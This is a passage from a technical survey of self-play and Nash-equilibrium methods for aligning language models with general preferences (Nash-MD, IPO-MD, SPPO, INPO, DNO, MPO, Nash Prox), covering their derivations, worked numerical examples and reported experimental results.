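Calandriello and colleagues combined the same mixture with the IPO loss. Their method, *IPO-MD*, draws both responses from the mixture, labels which one is preferred, and raises its probability relative to the other's. This is online IPO when β = 0 and IPO on pairs from the reference model when β = 1, where the opponent is fixed.

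| Method | First response | Second response | Which probabilities the update adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | current policy | current policy | both |
| Nash-MD-PG | current policy | mixture | the first |
| IPO-MD | mixture | mixture | both |

Calandriello and colleagues proved that the expected updates of IPO-MD and Nash-MD-PG contain the same expression for each response. Nash-MD-PG averages this expression over responses from the policy, while IPO-MD averages it over responses from the mixture and multiplies the result by 2/τ. At the same β and τ, the two methods therefore have the same stationary points but can approach them differently.

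Drawing from the mixture matters most when the policy has nearly stopped giving a response. For the earlier policy, which gives A 98% of the time, self-play compares A with C in about one pair in 50. If the reference model gives each response equally often, Nash-MD-PG at β = 0.125 compares them in one pair in 37, and IPO-MD in one in 30. Raising β to 0.5 increases IPO-MD's rate to one pair in seven.

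Mixing in the reference model restores some comparisons that self-play has almost stopped making. But it adds only responses that the reference model produces, and it doesn't favor uncertain comparisons. A good response that is rare under both models stays rare in the mixture, so mixing can't replace the exploratory response in an exploit–explore pair.

### What a fixed β aims at

With β fixed, the policy stops moving when it is the best reply to the mixture, and not to itself:

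π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ m)/τ).

Calandriello and colleagues worked out what this means for the mixture. Raising both sides to the power 1 − β and multiplying by π_ref(y)^β gives

m(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp((1 − β) P(y ≻ m)/τ).

This is the Nash condition with τ/(1 − β) in place of τ, so the *mixture* is a Nash policy for a game with a somewhat stronger penalty. At τ = 0.1 and β = 0.125, the penalty strength is about 0.114.

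The trained policy's log-odds differ from the reference model's by 1/(1 − β) times as much as the mixture's do, which is 14% more at β = 0.125 and twice as much at β = 0.5. The table gives the stationary points of the running example at τ = 0.1, and its last column shows the trained policy's duality gap in the original game.

| β | KL strength in the mixture's game | Mixture (A / B / C) | Trained policy (A / B / C) | Duality gap |
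|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 43.7 / 19.6 / 36.6% | the same | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0.114 | 43.8 / 20.6 / 35.6% | 45.2 / 19.1 / 35.7% | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 42.2 / 25.1 / 32.7% | 51.1 / 18.1 / 30.8% | 0.005 |
| 1 | unlimited | 33.3% each | 57.6 / 21.2 / 21.2% | 0.022 |

A β of 0.125 does almost no harm here. Larger values move the trained policy toward the best reply to a fixed opponent, which has the weaknesses of offline IPO. The difference between the policy and the mixture is easier to see when the penalty is weak. At τ = 0.01 and β = 0.5, the trained policy gives C 58% and B only 7%, and a rival that always answers C beats the policy 52.2% of the time but the mixture only 50.5% of the time.

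A developer who wants to get closer to the Nash policy can either lower β toward zero during training, if training remains stable, or deploy the mixture. To target a penalty strength of 0.1 with the mixture when β = 0.125, the developer would train with τ = 0.0875. Deploying the mixture requires running both the trained model and the reference model for every answer, which roughly doubles the computation if they are the same size.

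### Mixing one token at a time

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To sample exactly from the geometric mixture, a developer would have to divide by a constant that sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 2.5 billion responses are possible at a length of just two tokens. A developer could sample from an ordinary average of two models by tossing a coin and letting the chosen model write the whole response, but this method does not work for the geometric mixture.

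Munos and colleagues therefore mix the next-token predictions of the current policy and the reference model. At each position, both models compute logits from the prompt and the text so far. The program adds (1 − β) times the policy's logits to β times the reference model's, converts the sum to probabilities, and draws the next token. Calandriello and colleagues do the same for IPO-MD.

Token-by-token mixing gives a different distribution from the exact mixture, because it weights each token without accounting for what can follow. Suppose both models open with token *a* or token *b* half the time each. After *b*, they assign the same probabilities to what follows. After *a*, the policy continues with *x* 90% of the time and with *y* otherwise, while the reference model does the reverse. Token-by-token mixing opens with *a* 50% of the time, but the exact mixture at β = 0.5 does so only 37.5%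 of the time, because no complete response that begins with *a* is likely under both models.

Munos and colleagues do not analyse the effect of this difference. The proof of the τ/(1 − β) result requires the exact mixture, so with token-level mixing the formula indicates only the direction and rough size of the shift.

Sampling from the mixture also requires running two models for each token of the opponent's response. Tiapkin and colleagues considered Nash-MD for their experiments with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model but left it out because they estimated that it would take about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration with the existing implementation. They identify sampling from the mixture as the main bottleneck.

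### The experiments on β

Munos and colleagues tested eight mixing weights on summarizing Reddit posts. All the models started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and trained for 10,000 steps at τ = 0.008 against the preference model described earlier. PaLM 2 compared the models' summaries. The table gives each model's win rate against self-play (β = 0), against a model trained with an ordinary reward model, and against the reference model.

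| β | vs self-play | vs RLHF baseline | vs reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| 0.125 | 59.2% | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 50.4% | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.375 | 54.5% | 56.1% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 49.9% | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| 0.625 | 45.1% | 43.6% | 98.2% |
| 0.75 | 31.0% | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| 1 | 21.1% | 14.8% | 94.3% |

Heavy mixing clearly hurt, but the evidence that light mixing helps is weaker. Munos and colleagues conclude that β values from 0.125 to 0.375 consistently beat self-play, but the lead at 0.25 is well inside the 2.3-point margin of error. That margin covers only the sampling of comparisons, and the dip at 0.25 suggests that results also vary between training runs. When the training judge compared the models, with the KL penalty included, the lead of β = 0.125 over self-play shrank from 9.2 to 4.7 points above even.

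The model with β = 0.125 beat every other model under both judges. PaLM 2's results contain no cycle larger than the margin of error, so they provide little evidence about how well mixing works when preferences are cyclic. The change of target can't explain much of the gain either, because a β of 0.125 raises the effective penalty strength only from τ = 0.008 to 0.0091. If the gain is real, it probably comes from the path training takes.

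The model with β = 1 was trained only to beat the reference model, yet it did so less often than any other model in the table. A weak training signal is a more likely cause than the overfitting to the training judge that Munos and colleagues suspect. The reference model loses nearly every time, so good and mediocre summaries get almost the same label when compared with its summaries. Overfitting would be expected to raise the model's score under the training judge, but its score against the reference model was the lowest there too, at 93.3% with the penalty included.

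In their news-summary experiment, Calandriello and colleagues found that IPO-MD did no better than online IPO. They tried β = 0.125 and 0.25, and 0.125 worked better for both IPO-MD and Nash-MD-PG. In a separate sweep with a lower learning rate, mixing helped IPO-MD most of the time. IPO-MD's lead over Nash-MD-PG can't be attributed to drawing both responses from the mixture alone, because the best settings used τ = 1 for IPO-MD and τ = 0.008 for Nash-MD-PG, which gave the two runs different targets.

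In Tiapkin and colleagues' synthetic game, Nash-MD was as unsteady as online IPO, and their method with the second penalty did better.

Nash-MD is available in TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, where the *Nash-MD Trainer* page now lists it as an experimental feature. Several of the researchers behind these papers contributed the code, which mixes next-token logits. The `mixture_coef` setting controls the mixing weight, and `beta` controls the KL strength. The mixing weight defaults to 0.5, well above the 0.125 that did best in both summary experiments. Developers can supply a list of values to change it between passes through the data.

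The judge also needs to be chosen carefully, because a reward model that scores each response separately cannot represent cyclic preferences, however the developer chooses the opponent. In 2025, Hugging Face offered a judge that compares two responses directly, with a reward model as an alternative. The current example uses a reward model that scores responses separately.

### Signs of a badly chosen β

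If β is too high, the policy soon wins nearly all its comparisons with the mixture but stops improving against its own earlier checkpoints. The high win rate is easy to spot because the Hugging Face trainer logs the average probability of beating the mixture. In the running example at β = 0.5, the policy beats the mixture only 50.8% of the time once it has settled, so a win rate that stays near 100% means the opponent is too weak for the policy to learn much from it.

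Mixing can also damage the opponent's text. The trainer records how often responses from the policy and the mixture reach an end-of-text marker. If the mixture's rate falls well below the policy's, many of the mixture's responses are running on until the length limit, and the policy may be winning because it finishes its answers.

A β that is too low is harder to detect. When β is near zero, the policy and the mixture are almost the same model, so the policy's win rate against the mixture stays around 50% whether or not training is making progress. The developer has to compare checkpoints with a fixed set of opponents and look for win rates that rise and fall, or for checkpoints that beat one another in a cycle. A small τ or a high learning rate can cause the same swings, so it is worth changing β on its own before concluding that it is the cause.

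## Turning a batch of self-play comparisons into the next model

Online IPO and Nash-MD-PG draw new responses after every small update. Many developers work in rounds instead. They freeze the current policy, have it answer thousands of prompts, label the answers, train on the whole batch, and start again from the new policy. The opponent stays fixed throughout round t as π_t, the policy at the start of that round.

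Training all the way to the best reply in each round can make the policy cycle, as happened in the loop that Chen, He and colleagues studied. Self-play preference optimization (SPPO), iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO) and Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), all from 2024, limit each round by adding a penalty for moving away from the current policy, π_t. All three make responses that beat π_t more likely and responses that lose to it less likely. They differ in how they turn labels into that change, which determines how many labels they need and where the responses may come from.

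### SPPO fits each response to its win rate

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, look for the policy that maximises

P(π ≻ π_t) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_t).

With a small step size η, leaving π_t costs a lot and the policy moves little. The solution is

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z_t,

where Z_t rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Game theorists know this as the *multiplicative-weights update*. It has no penalty for leaving the reference model, so SPPO aims at the unpenalised Nash policy.

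In the running example, suppose π_t gives A, B and C one third each. A wins 56.7% of its comparisons with this mix, and B and C each win 46.7%. At η = 1, the update multiplies A's probability by e^0.567 = 1.76 and B's and C's by e^0.467 = 1.59. After rescaling, A has 35.6% and B and C have 32.2% each. At η = 10, A would have 57.6%.

Nobody can apply this formula to every possible paragraph, so Wu and colleagues turn it into a loss. Taking logarithms gives

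log[π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)] = η P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t.

IPO and DPO compare two responses, which cancels log Z_t. SPPO keeps each response separate, replaces log Z_t with η/2, and minimises

(log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − η(P̂(y ≻ π_t) − ½))²,

where P̂ is an estimated win rate. The loss raises a response that wins more than half its comparisons and lowers one that wins fewer. At the start of a round the logarithm is zero, so the first gradient step is a policy-gradient step with the win rate as the reward and ½ as the baseline.

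Wu and colleagues prefer a separate target for each response because a pairwise loss controls only the gap between the two. If the target gap is 1, a model can meet it by lowering the winner's log-probability by 2 and the loser's by 3. SPPO's loss requires the winner's log-probability to rise and the loser's to fall.

Replacing log Z_t with η/2 is accurate only for small steps. A policy wins exactly half the time against itself, so log Z_t is never below η/2, and the two are equal only when every response ties. In the running example at η = 1, log Z_t is 0.501, so the error is negligible. But Wu and colleagues trained with η = 1,000, where log Z_t is 565.6 and the approximation gives 500. The loss's target is then for A's probability to rise by a factor of e^66.7, which is impossible because A starts at one third and can at most triple.

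Individual responses start with far smaller probabilities, but the target for a response that wins 80% of the time would still be to raise its log-probability by 300. Each round made a single pass over about 20,000 prompts at a low learning rate, so the model presumably stopped well short of such targets. In practice, the loss then mostly pushes each response's log-probability in proportion to its win rate minus one half.

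Wu and colleagues proved that an even mixture of all the policies from T rounds has a duality gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, if each round solves its problem exactly and η shrinks at the same rate. The theorem doesn't cover their experiments, because they used three rounds with a very large η and kept the last policy instead of the mixture.

### What a win rate costs in labels

To estimate win rates, Wu and colleagues draw five responses to each prompt and compare every pair. Five responses make ten pairs, and eight would make 28. With five, each response is compared with four others. If the judge answers only yes or no, a win rate estimated from four labels has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/4). For an evenly matched response this is 0.25, which is larger than A's lead of 0.10 over B and C in the running example.

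A judge that returns probabilities removes some of this noise. The rest comes from which opponents happened to be in the batch. For example, A scores 80% against four copies of B but 40% against four copies of C.

SPPO also includes each response's comparison with itself, which counts as half a win. A response that beats all four others therefore gets 0.9 instead of 1. This shrinks both the margin over one half and the noise by a fifth, so the steps become smaller but no more reliable.

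Wu and colleagues used PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model that compares two responses directly, as the judge. After estimating the win rates, they kept only the responses with the highest and lowest PairRM scores for each prompt. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own answers. The *length-controlled* win rate is statistically adjusted for GPT-4 Turbo's preference for long answers.

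Three rounds of SPPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 17.1% to 28.5%. With the same data procedure, DPO peaked at 24.2% and IPO at 23.8%, and both had fallen by the third round. A DPO model trained by the company Snorkel with the same prompts and judge reached 26.4%. SPPO also raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.9% to 38.8%.

The ranking depended on the judge. With PairRM as the judge, IPO's final model beat SPPO's. IPO's answers had grown to an average of 2,760 characters, compared with 2,163 for SPPO's, and Wu and colleagues think IPO was exploiting PairRM's bias toward longer answers.

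Making ten comparisons per prompt, rather than one, added little to the win-rate estimates. When the two kept responses' win rates were estimated only from their comparison with each other, the final result was 28.3%, almost the same as the 28.5% from all five responses. Both versions used all five responses to choose which two to keep, so the extra comparisons may still have been useful for selection.

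### INPO needs one label per pair

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoid estimating win rates altogether. They also restore the penalty for leaving the reference model. Their next policy is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(ητ) · π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)).

This is ordinary online mirror descent with mixing weight ητ, which Munos and colleagues compared with Nash-MD. If an update leaves the policy unchanged, that policy satisfies the Nash condition at strength τ, whatever the step size.

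To get a loss, define

g(y) = log π(y) − ητ log π_ref(y) − (1 − ητ) log π_t(y).

For the next policy, g(y) − g(y′) equals η times the difference between the two responses' win rates against π_t. INPO fits this equation with a single verdict per pair:

(g(y_w) − g(y_l) − η/2)².

The label can replace the difference in win rates for the same reason as in offline IPO, with π_t in place of the dataset's distribution. Averaging the label (1 if y won, 0 if it lost) over y′ with y fixed gives P(y ≻ π_t), because y′ comes from π_t. Averaging over y with y′ fixed gives 1 − P(y′ ≻ π_t). Since π_t wins half the time against itself, the loss then differs only by a constant from one that uses the true win rates.

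Both averages require that y and y′ are independent draws from π_t. If y′ comes from another source, averaging the label over y′ gives y's win rate against that source instead of against π_t. Suppose the current policy is the even mix and the developer pairs each of its responses with an outside response that is always C. B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C 40% of the time, so training on these labels raises B by 0.2η and lowers A by 0.1η, both relative to C. The correct update raises A by 0.1η relative to both B and C and leaves those two level. Collecting more labels of the same kind would reduce the noise in the update but would not correct this error.

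A response that wasn't sampled from π_t therefore needs its own win-rate estimate, made by comparing it with several responses that were. This applies to answers from a stronger model and to the exploratory response in an exploit–explore pair. Pure self-play pairs don't need these extra comparisons, but INPO has no mechanism for finding good responses that its policy rarely generates. Nan and colleagues later tried to address this limitation.

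### How INPO chose its pairs in practice

For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues drew eight responses and ran a knockout tournament. After the first four comparisons, they compared winners with winners and losers with losers until they had an overall winner and an overall loser. They then compared those two and kept the pair if the winner won again. This takes 11 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 28. The selected responses are not independent draws, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

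A smaller version of the running example shows the effect. We draw five responses from the unpenalised Nash policy (with probabilities A 1/3, B 1/6, C 1/2), rank them by their average win rate within the batch, and keep the best and the worst.

| Response | Best in the batch | Worst in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| A | 35.9% | 36.7% |
| B | 23.9% | 27.4% |
| C | 36.7% | 32.4% |

At this policy, the updates to each response's probability cancel out if the pairs are independent. But with best-against-worst pairs, the one-label loss keeps raising the probability of C and lowering that of B, even though no rival beats the policy. The shift is modest here, but it means that training on the selected pairs moves the model toward a somewhat different policy from the one in the theorem.

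Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B model for three rounds, with about 20,000 new prompts in each. In the notation used here, their step size η was about 133 and τ was 0.0025, so the mixing weight ητ was one third. They compared INPO with iterative DPO, using one judge that scores each response separately and another that compares two responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

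| Training method | Judge that scores each response | Judge that compares two responses |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 28.3% | 28.5% |
| INPO | 37.5% | 41.5% |

The starting model scored 16.0%. INPO led by 13 points with the comparing judge and by 9.2 points with the scoring judge, which cannot represent cyclic preferences. Most of the lead must therefore come from something other than handling such preferences. Tuning may explain part of it, because Zhang and colleagues searched over five step sizes for INPO but took the DPO recipe from earlier work.

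The reference penalty helped. Without it, the result with the comparing judge fell from 41.5% to 37.5%, and the answers became slightly longer.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) extended INPO's update to text-to-image diffusion models, replacing its squared loss with a logistic one.

### DNO admits responses from other models

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, use the same target policy as SPPO but fit it through pairs. For responses y and y′, let

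Δ = (1/η) · (log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − log[π(y′)/π_t(y′)]).

The next policy should make Δ equal to the difference P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t). DNO applies the logistic function σ to both Δ and this difference, then minimises the cross-entropy between the results, which is the usual loss for predicting a probability.

The target contains each response's own win rate against π_t, so the two responses can come from any source, including a stronger model. The source still affects how accurately a finite batch determines the next policy. Rosset and colleagues show that the error is smallest when both responses resemble what the next policy will produce, and they recommend drawing mostly from π_t. They contrast this with training a reward model to learn what people prefer, where two distinct sources are better.

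Rosset and colleagues also proved that each exact round improves on the last. Staying at π_t would score one half in the round's objective, so the policy that maximises it must satisfy

P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ ½ + KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t)/η.

They call this monotonic improvement. But when preferences are cyclic, each policy can beat the one before it without any overall progress. If C beats A, B beats C, and A beats B, training can move from A to C to B and back to A, with each new policy beating the last. Beating the previous checkpoint is therefore no evidence that a policy is closer to the Nash policy.

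### From win rates to ratings

The practical version of DNO replaces most of these ingredients. In each round:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, and a stronger model (GPT-4 in the original work) adds one of its own.
2. The stronger model rates all the responses.
3. The developer keeps pairs whose ratings differ by a large enough margin.
4. The policy trains on these pairs with the DPO loss, using π_t as the reference model.

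A prompt can contribute several pairs, unlike in SPPO and INPO, where only the best and worst responses survive.

The margin filter is meant to justify the DPO loss, which treats the better response as certain to win. DNO's own target probability can't exceed σ(1), or about 73%, because win rates differ by at most 1. Rosset and colleagues raise this limit by multiplying the win rates and the log-ratio coefficient by the same constant, which leaves the ideal next policy unchanged. For a target of 95%, the constant must be about 6 if the win rates differ by 50 percentage points, but about 29 if they differ by 10. Because large constants make the estimate less accurate, Rosset and colleagues discard pairs with small margins.

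This reasoning works less well as training succeeds. At the unpenalised Nash policy, every response wins exactly half its comparisons with the policy, so the true margin between any two responses is zero. Any pair that passes the filter does so because of noise or because the ratings measure something other than the win rate against the policy.

Ratings also remove cycles from the data, because responses ranked by score can't form a cycle. DNO's theory covers cyclic preferences, but its practical version can't learn a cycle among the responses to a single prompt.

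Rosset and colleagues' best model started from Orca-2.5, which has 7 billion parameters. Its headline result, like the others from 2024, is a length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Method | Starting model | Source of labels | Rounds | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct | PairRM | 3 | 17.1% | 28.5% |
| SPPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM | 3 | 22.9% | 38.8% |
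| INPO | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 8B preference model | 3 | 16.0% | 41.5% |
| DNO | Orca-2.5 7B | GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 7% | 33% |

The results in the table can't be used to rank the methods because their starting models, judges and prompts differ too much. DNO also learned from GPT-4 Turbo's answers, and GPT-4 Turbo was the opponent in the test.

### The 2026 study of DNO

In November 2026, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues published *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, an independent re-implementation of practical DNO. They had run the experiments in 2024 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. GPT-4o wrote the outside answers and rated all the responses from 0 to 6. It also judged the final test, in which it was one of the two opponents.

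Three rounds raised Llama's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral's from 6.8% to 18.4%. When larger open models replaced GPT-4o as the rater, both models kept most of their gains. The 8B Llama kept 62% with Llama 3.1 70B, and the 7B Mistral kept 82% with Mistral Large. Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the outside answers in those runs, so the results show only that GPT-4o isn't needed for the rating step.

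To find out which parts of the recipe mattered, they removed them one at a time from a separate Llama run.

| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No GPT-4o answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| GPT-4o's answer always counts as better | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that GPT-4o's answer won | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
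| No pairs carried over from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Without GPT-4o's answers, the model gained 5.3 points instead of 12.2, so more than half of DNO's gain on this measure depended on responses from outside the policy. The two versions that favour GPT-4o's answers suggest that outside responses help most when the policy's own responses can beat them. By the third round, Llama's responses had a slightly higher average rating than GPT-4o's.

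The raw win rates of four of the five versions are within about a point of one another, so the full recipe's advantage appears almost entirely after the length correction. The full recipe also produced by far the longest answers, and nobody has checked the correction on answers of that length. The version without earlier pairs is a partial exception. It started from a different checkpoint, and it scored 9.9 points below a full run from that checkpoint on the corrected win rate and 3.5 points below on the raw one.

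GPT-4o's many roles are a further problem because a judge tends to favour models trained on its own output. Some of the gain may therefore reflect greater resemblance to GPT-4o's answers rather than better quality. Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration only once and did not test cyclic preferences. They also ran SPPO, which ended slightly below the starting model, but they tuned only its learning rate and draw no conclusion from the result.

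DNO is fairly expensive to run. Three rounds on about 64,000 prompts took about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o and 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs.

### Which pairs to keep

In Tsai and colleagues' experiments, changing the number of responses per prompt or the minimum rating margin for selecting pairs made little difference to the win rate. Sampling one, three, five or seven responses per prompt gave length-controlled win rates between 43.9% and 46.0%, with no trend. In another set of runs, raising the minimum margin from one rating point to five cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but the win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%.

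Every run in these sweeps used a filter, so they don't show that the filter is useless. Changing the margin also changes how many updates the model receives and how often GPT-4o's answer is the preferred one. Still, the theory gives no reason to expect such similar results from margins of one and five. A four-point gap on a rating scale may be a poor measure of the gap in win rates that DNO's derivation needs.

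Another weakness of a margin filter is that it relies on the judge's confidence. In *S-SPPO*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how similar in meaning the two responses were in the pairs that SPPO selects. They used an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. PairRM often gave near-duplicates win rates far from one half. SPPO treats those win rates as exact targets, so it trains hard on differences that may be only noise in the judge's ratings.

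Their remedy shrinks the target as the responses become more alike. If S is the similarity, from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for the same meaning, the new win rate is

½ + (1 − S) · (P̂ − ½).

An estimated win rate of 90% becomes 52% when S is 0.95, and 78% when S is 0.3. S-SPPO also adds a loss term that pushes apart the model's internal representations of the two responses. This term is meant to keep the model from treating different responses as the same once many targets are close to one half.

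On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, S-SPPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 41.0%, against 38.8% for SPPO. With a newer version of the AlpacaEval judge, the rates were 47.5% for S-SPPO and 44.8% for SPPO. Under that judge, shrinking the targets alone produced 46.2%, and the representation term alone produced 45.2%. S-SPPO adds about five seconds to a 66-minute round.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues also argue that S-SPPO prevents a collapse during training, but the evidence is weak. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions, SPPO's score fell from 31.0% to 29.8% over three rounds, while S-SPPO's rose from 30.0% to 31.5%. Both changes are smaller than the sampling error, which is about two points on a test of that size.

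They proved that shrinking the targets leaves a valid constant-sum game, because similarity is the same in both directions and the two adjusted win rates still sum to 1. But the new game can have a different Nash policy. Suppose A and B in the running example have a similarity of 0.75 and neither resembles C. A's 80% win rate over B shrinks to 57.5%, and the unpenalised Nash policy changes from 33% A, 17% B and 50% C to 53%, 27% and 20%. If people do prefer A to B 80% of the time, a policy that always answers A beats the new Nash policy in 56% of comparisons.

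Whether that is a correction or an error depends on whether the original preference was real. An embedding model gives almost identical representations to two mathematical answers that differ by a minus sign, but only one can be right. Chen, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reply that their method only weakens the preference between two such responses and never reverses it. That is true of each pair alone, but in a cycle of three responses, weakening one preference changes how often the policy should give each of them.

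## Using earlier and additional models as opponents

SPPO, INPO and DNO all train against the latest policy. When preferences are cyclic, training this way can go in circles. In the running example, the best reply to A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A.

Smaller steps make the circle smoother but don't break it. Under SPPO's exact update, each round changes KL(π* ‖ π_t), the distance from the unpenalised Nash policy π*, by

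log Z_t − η/2.

This follows from averaging the logarithm of the update over responses drawn from π*, which in this example wins exactly half its comparisons with any policy. Since log Z_t is never below η/2, no round brings the policy closer to π*. Near π*, a full loop takes about 63 updates at η = 1, and the policy's swings grow by 37% per loop. At η = 0.1, a loop takes about 630 updates, and the swings grow by 3% per loop.

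A penalty for leaving the reference model pulls the policy toward the Nash policy. With a penalty strength of τ = 0.01, INPO's exact update spirals in toward its Nash policy when the step size η is 1 but spirals away from it when η is 3. Circling can therefore come from a weak penalty or from large steps. The remedies below add something else to steady the policy.

### The average can settle while the latest policy circles

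The average of all past policies approaches the Nash policy even if the latest policy never does. Game theorists call this *average-iterate convergence*, in contrast to the last-iterate convergence that Munos and colleagues proved for Nash-MD. This happens because SPPO's update favours responses that beat the current policy. If a response kept beating the average by a fixed margin, then with small enough steps its probability would keep growing until it passed 1, which is impossible.

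Deploying the average policy means picking one of its checkpoints at random to answer each prompt. Averaging the checkpoints' weights would not give the same policy, because a model's probabilities are not a linear function of its weights. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* objects that deploying the average policy requires storing and serving many models.

Early checkpoints also tend to be weaker. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) lists raw AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates of 23.5%, 27.6% and 31.0% for SPPO's three rounds on Mistral-7B. An even mixture of those three policies would score 27.4%, so a developer who served it instead of the final policy would give up 3.6 points against the benchmark's reference model in exchange for a guarantee about the worst-case opponent.

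*Fictitious play*, a method from the early 1950s, uses the average during training as well, making each new policy the best reply to the average of all earlier ones. In the running example, each new policy can still always give a single response, but the shares of rounds spent on A, B and C approach 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. For a language model, this means drawing opponents from a growing set of checkpoints.

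Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), which Swamy and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a similar drawback, since its guarantee covers only the average of the policies produced during training. SPO plays against its current policy, so training needs no archive of earlier ones. According to Tang and colleagues, it follows the same exponential update as SPPO.

### An old copy as opponent or as anchor

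Keeping a moving average of the model's weights takes less memory than storing many past models, because it needs only one extra copy. After each update, the averaged weights become (1 − κ) times their old value plus κ times the new weights, so they reflect roughly the last 1/κ updates. Munos and colleagues proposed using this averaged model as the opponent, a method called *Nash-EMA* (for exponential moving average). However, averaging the weights does not give the true average of the past policies.

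A lagging opponent can also make the circling worse. Suppose the policy now answers A so often that C beats it. The averaged model still answers A less often than the policy does, so A may keep beating it, and training then keeps making A more likely. Near the unpenalised Nash policy, this delay widens the swings, and the penalty for moving away from the reference model has to counteract that.

An old copy can also serve as an *anchor*, a model that the policy is penalized for moving away from. The opponent is then still the current policy, so training responds immediately when A has become too common, while the anchor slows how quickly the policy changes.

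*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO) uses the solution of each penalised game as the anchor for the next. In the running example at τ = 0.1, starting from an even mix, the distance from the unpenalised Nash policy falls from 0.087 to 0.038, 0.019 and 0.010 over three stages. MPO can therefore approach the unpenalised target without an extremely small τ, which would slow training because the largest step the theory treats as safe shrinks with τ. With η = τ, halving the distance to a stage's solution takes up to 70 updates at τ = 0.1 but up to 6,900 at τ = 0.01.

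The practical version, which the convergence proof doesn't cover, freezes the opponent along with the anchor and replaces both after a set number of updates. Each stage then moves toward the best reply to a frozen policy, which amounts to one large SPPO step. Tang and colleagues similarly describe MPO as SPPO's kind of update with several policy updates in each round. In the running example, completing each stage this way raises the distance from 0.087 to 0.207 and then 0.376.

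The experiments show that refreshing the opponent helps, but not that cycles are the reason. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on safety prompts for three rounds. GPT-4o compared its answers with the starting model's, and the trained model won 79.5% of the time, lost 9.6% and tied the rest. A model trained on the same number of prompts without self-play won only 30.1% and tied 54.2%. Keeping the reference model fixed also gave worse results than refreshing it. But safety is close to a single scale, and a fixed reference limits how far the model can move along it, so refreshing would do better here even if preferences had no cycles. On a set of general benchmarks, four rounds raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average score only from 33.2 to 34.0.

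### When plain self-play is stable

Tiapkin and colleagues worked out how strong the reference penalty must be for their proof that plain self-play gradients (online IPO) converge. The condition is

τm ≥ G².

G limits how much the policy's probabilities can change for a given change in the model's parameters. The constant m sets a minimum strength for the training signal away from the Nash policy. The squared length of the gradient must be at least 2m times the suboptimality, which is half the duality gap. Together, the penalty and the training signal must be strong enough for the policy to approach the best reply to its opponent faster than that reply changes. The best reply changes because each update changes the opponent, and if the penalty is weak, a small change in the opponent can change the best reply a lot.

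The condition is sufficient, but it may be far stricter than necessary. With the constants that Tiapkin and colleagues derive for a table of probabilities, the running example would need a τ of about 13. At that strength, the Nash policy can shift the odds between two responses by at most 8%. But small enough exact gradient steps converge near this example's Nash policy for any positive τ. Tiapkin and colleagues say that a similar method doesn't need the condition when it adjusts the probabilities directly, and that they don't know whether neural networks need it.

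The remedy adds a second penalty, of strength τ_prox, for moving away from the previous outer round's policy. Within a round, the two penalties are equivalent to a single penalty of strength τ + τ_prox, anchored at a geometric mixture of the reference model and the previous policy. The developer can make τ_prox large enough for self-play to converge in this easier game, then use the resulting policy as the new anchor.

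This *proximal* loop slows progress but doesn't change the final target. Once the policy stops changing, it equals the previous policy, so the second penalty has no effect and only the original Nash condition at strength τ remains. If each round is solved almost exactly, the upper bound on the distance from the Nash policy shrinks by a factor of 1 + τ/(2τ_prox) per round. At τ_prox = 10τ, the bound halves about every 14 rounds.

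*Nash Prox*, the version for neural networks, replaces separate rounds with a moving-average anchor. It still draws both responses from the current policy and needs one label per pair. For a preference probability p, its loss is the squared difference between

[τ · h_ref(y, y′) + τ_prox · h_avg(y, y′)]/(τ + τ_prox) and (p − ½)/(τ + τ_prox),

where h_ref and h_avg are the shifts in log-odds from the reference model and from the averaged model.

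### What the Nash Prox experiments found

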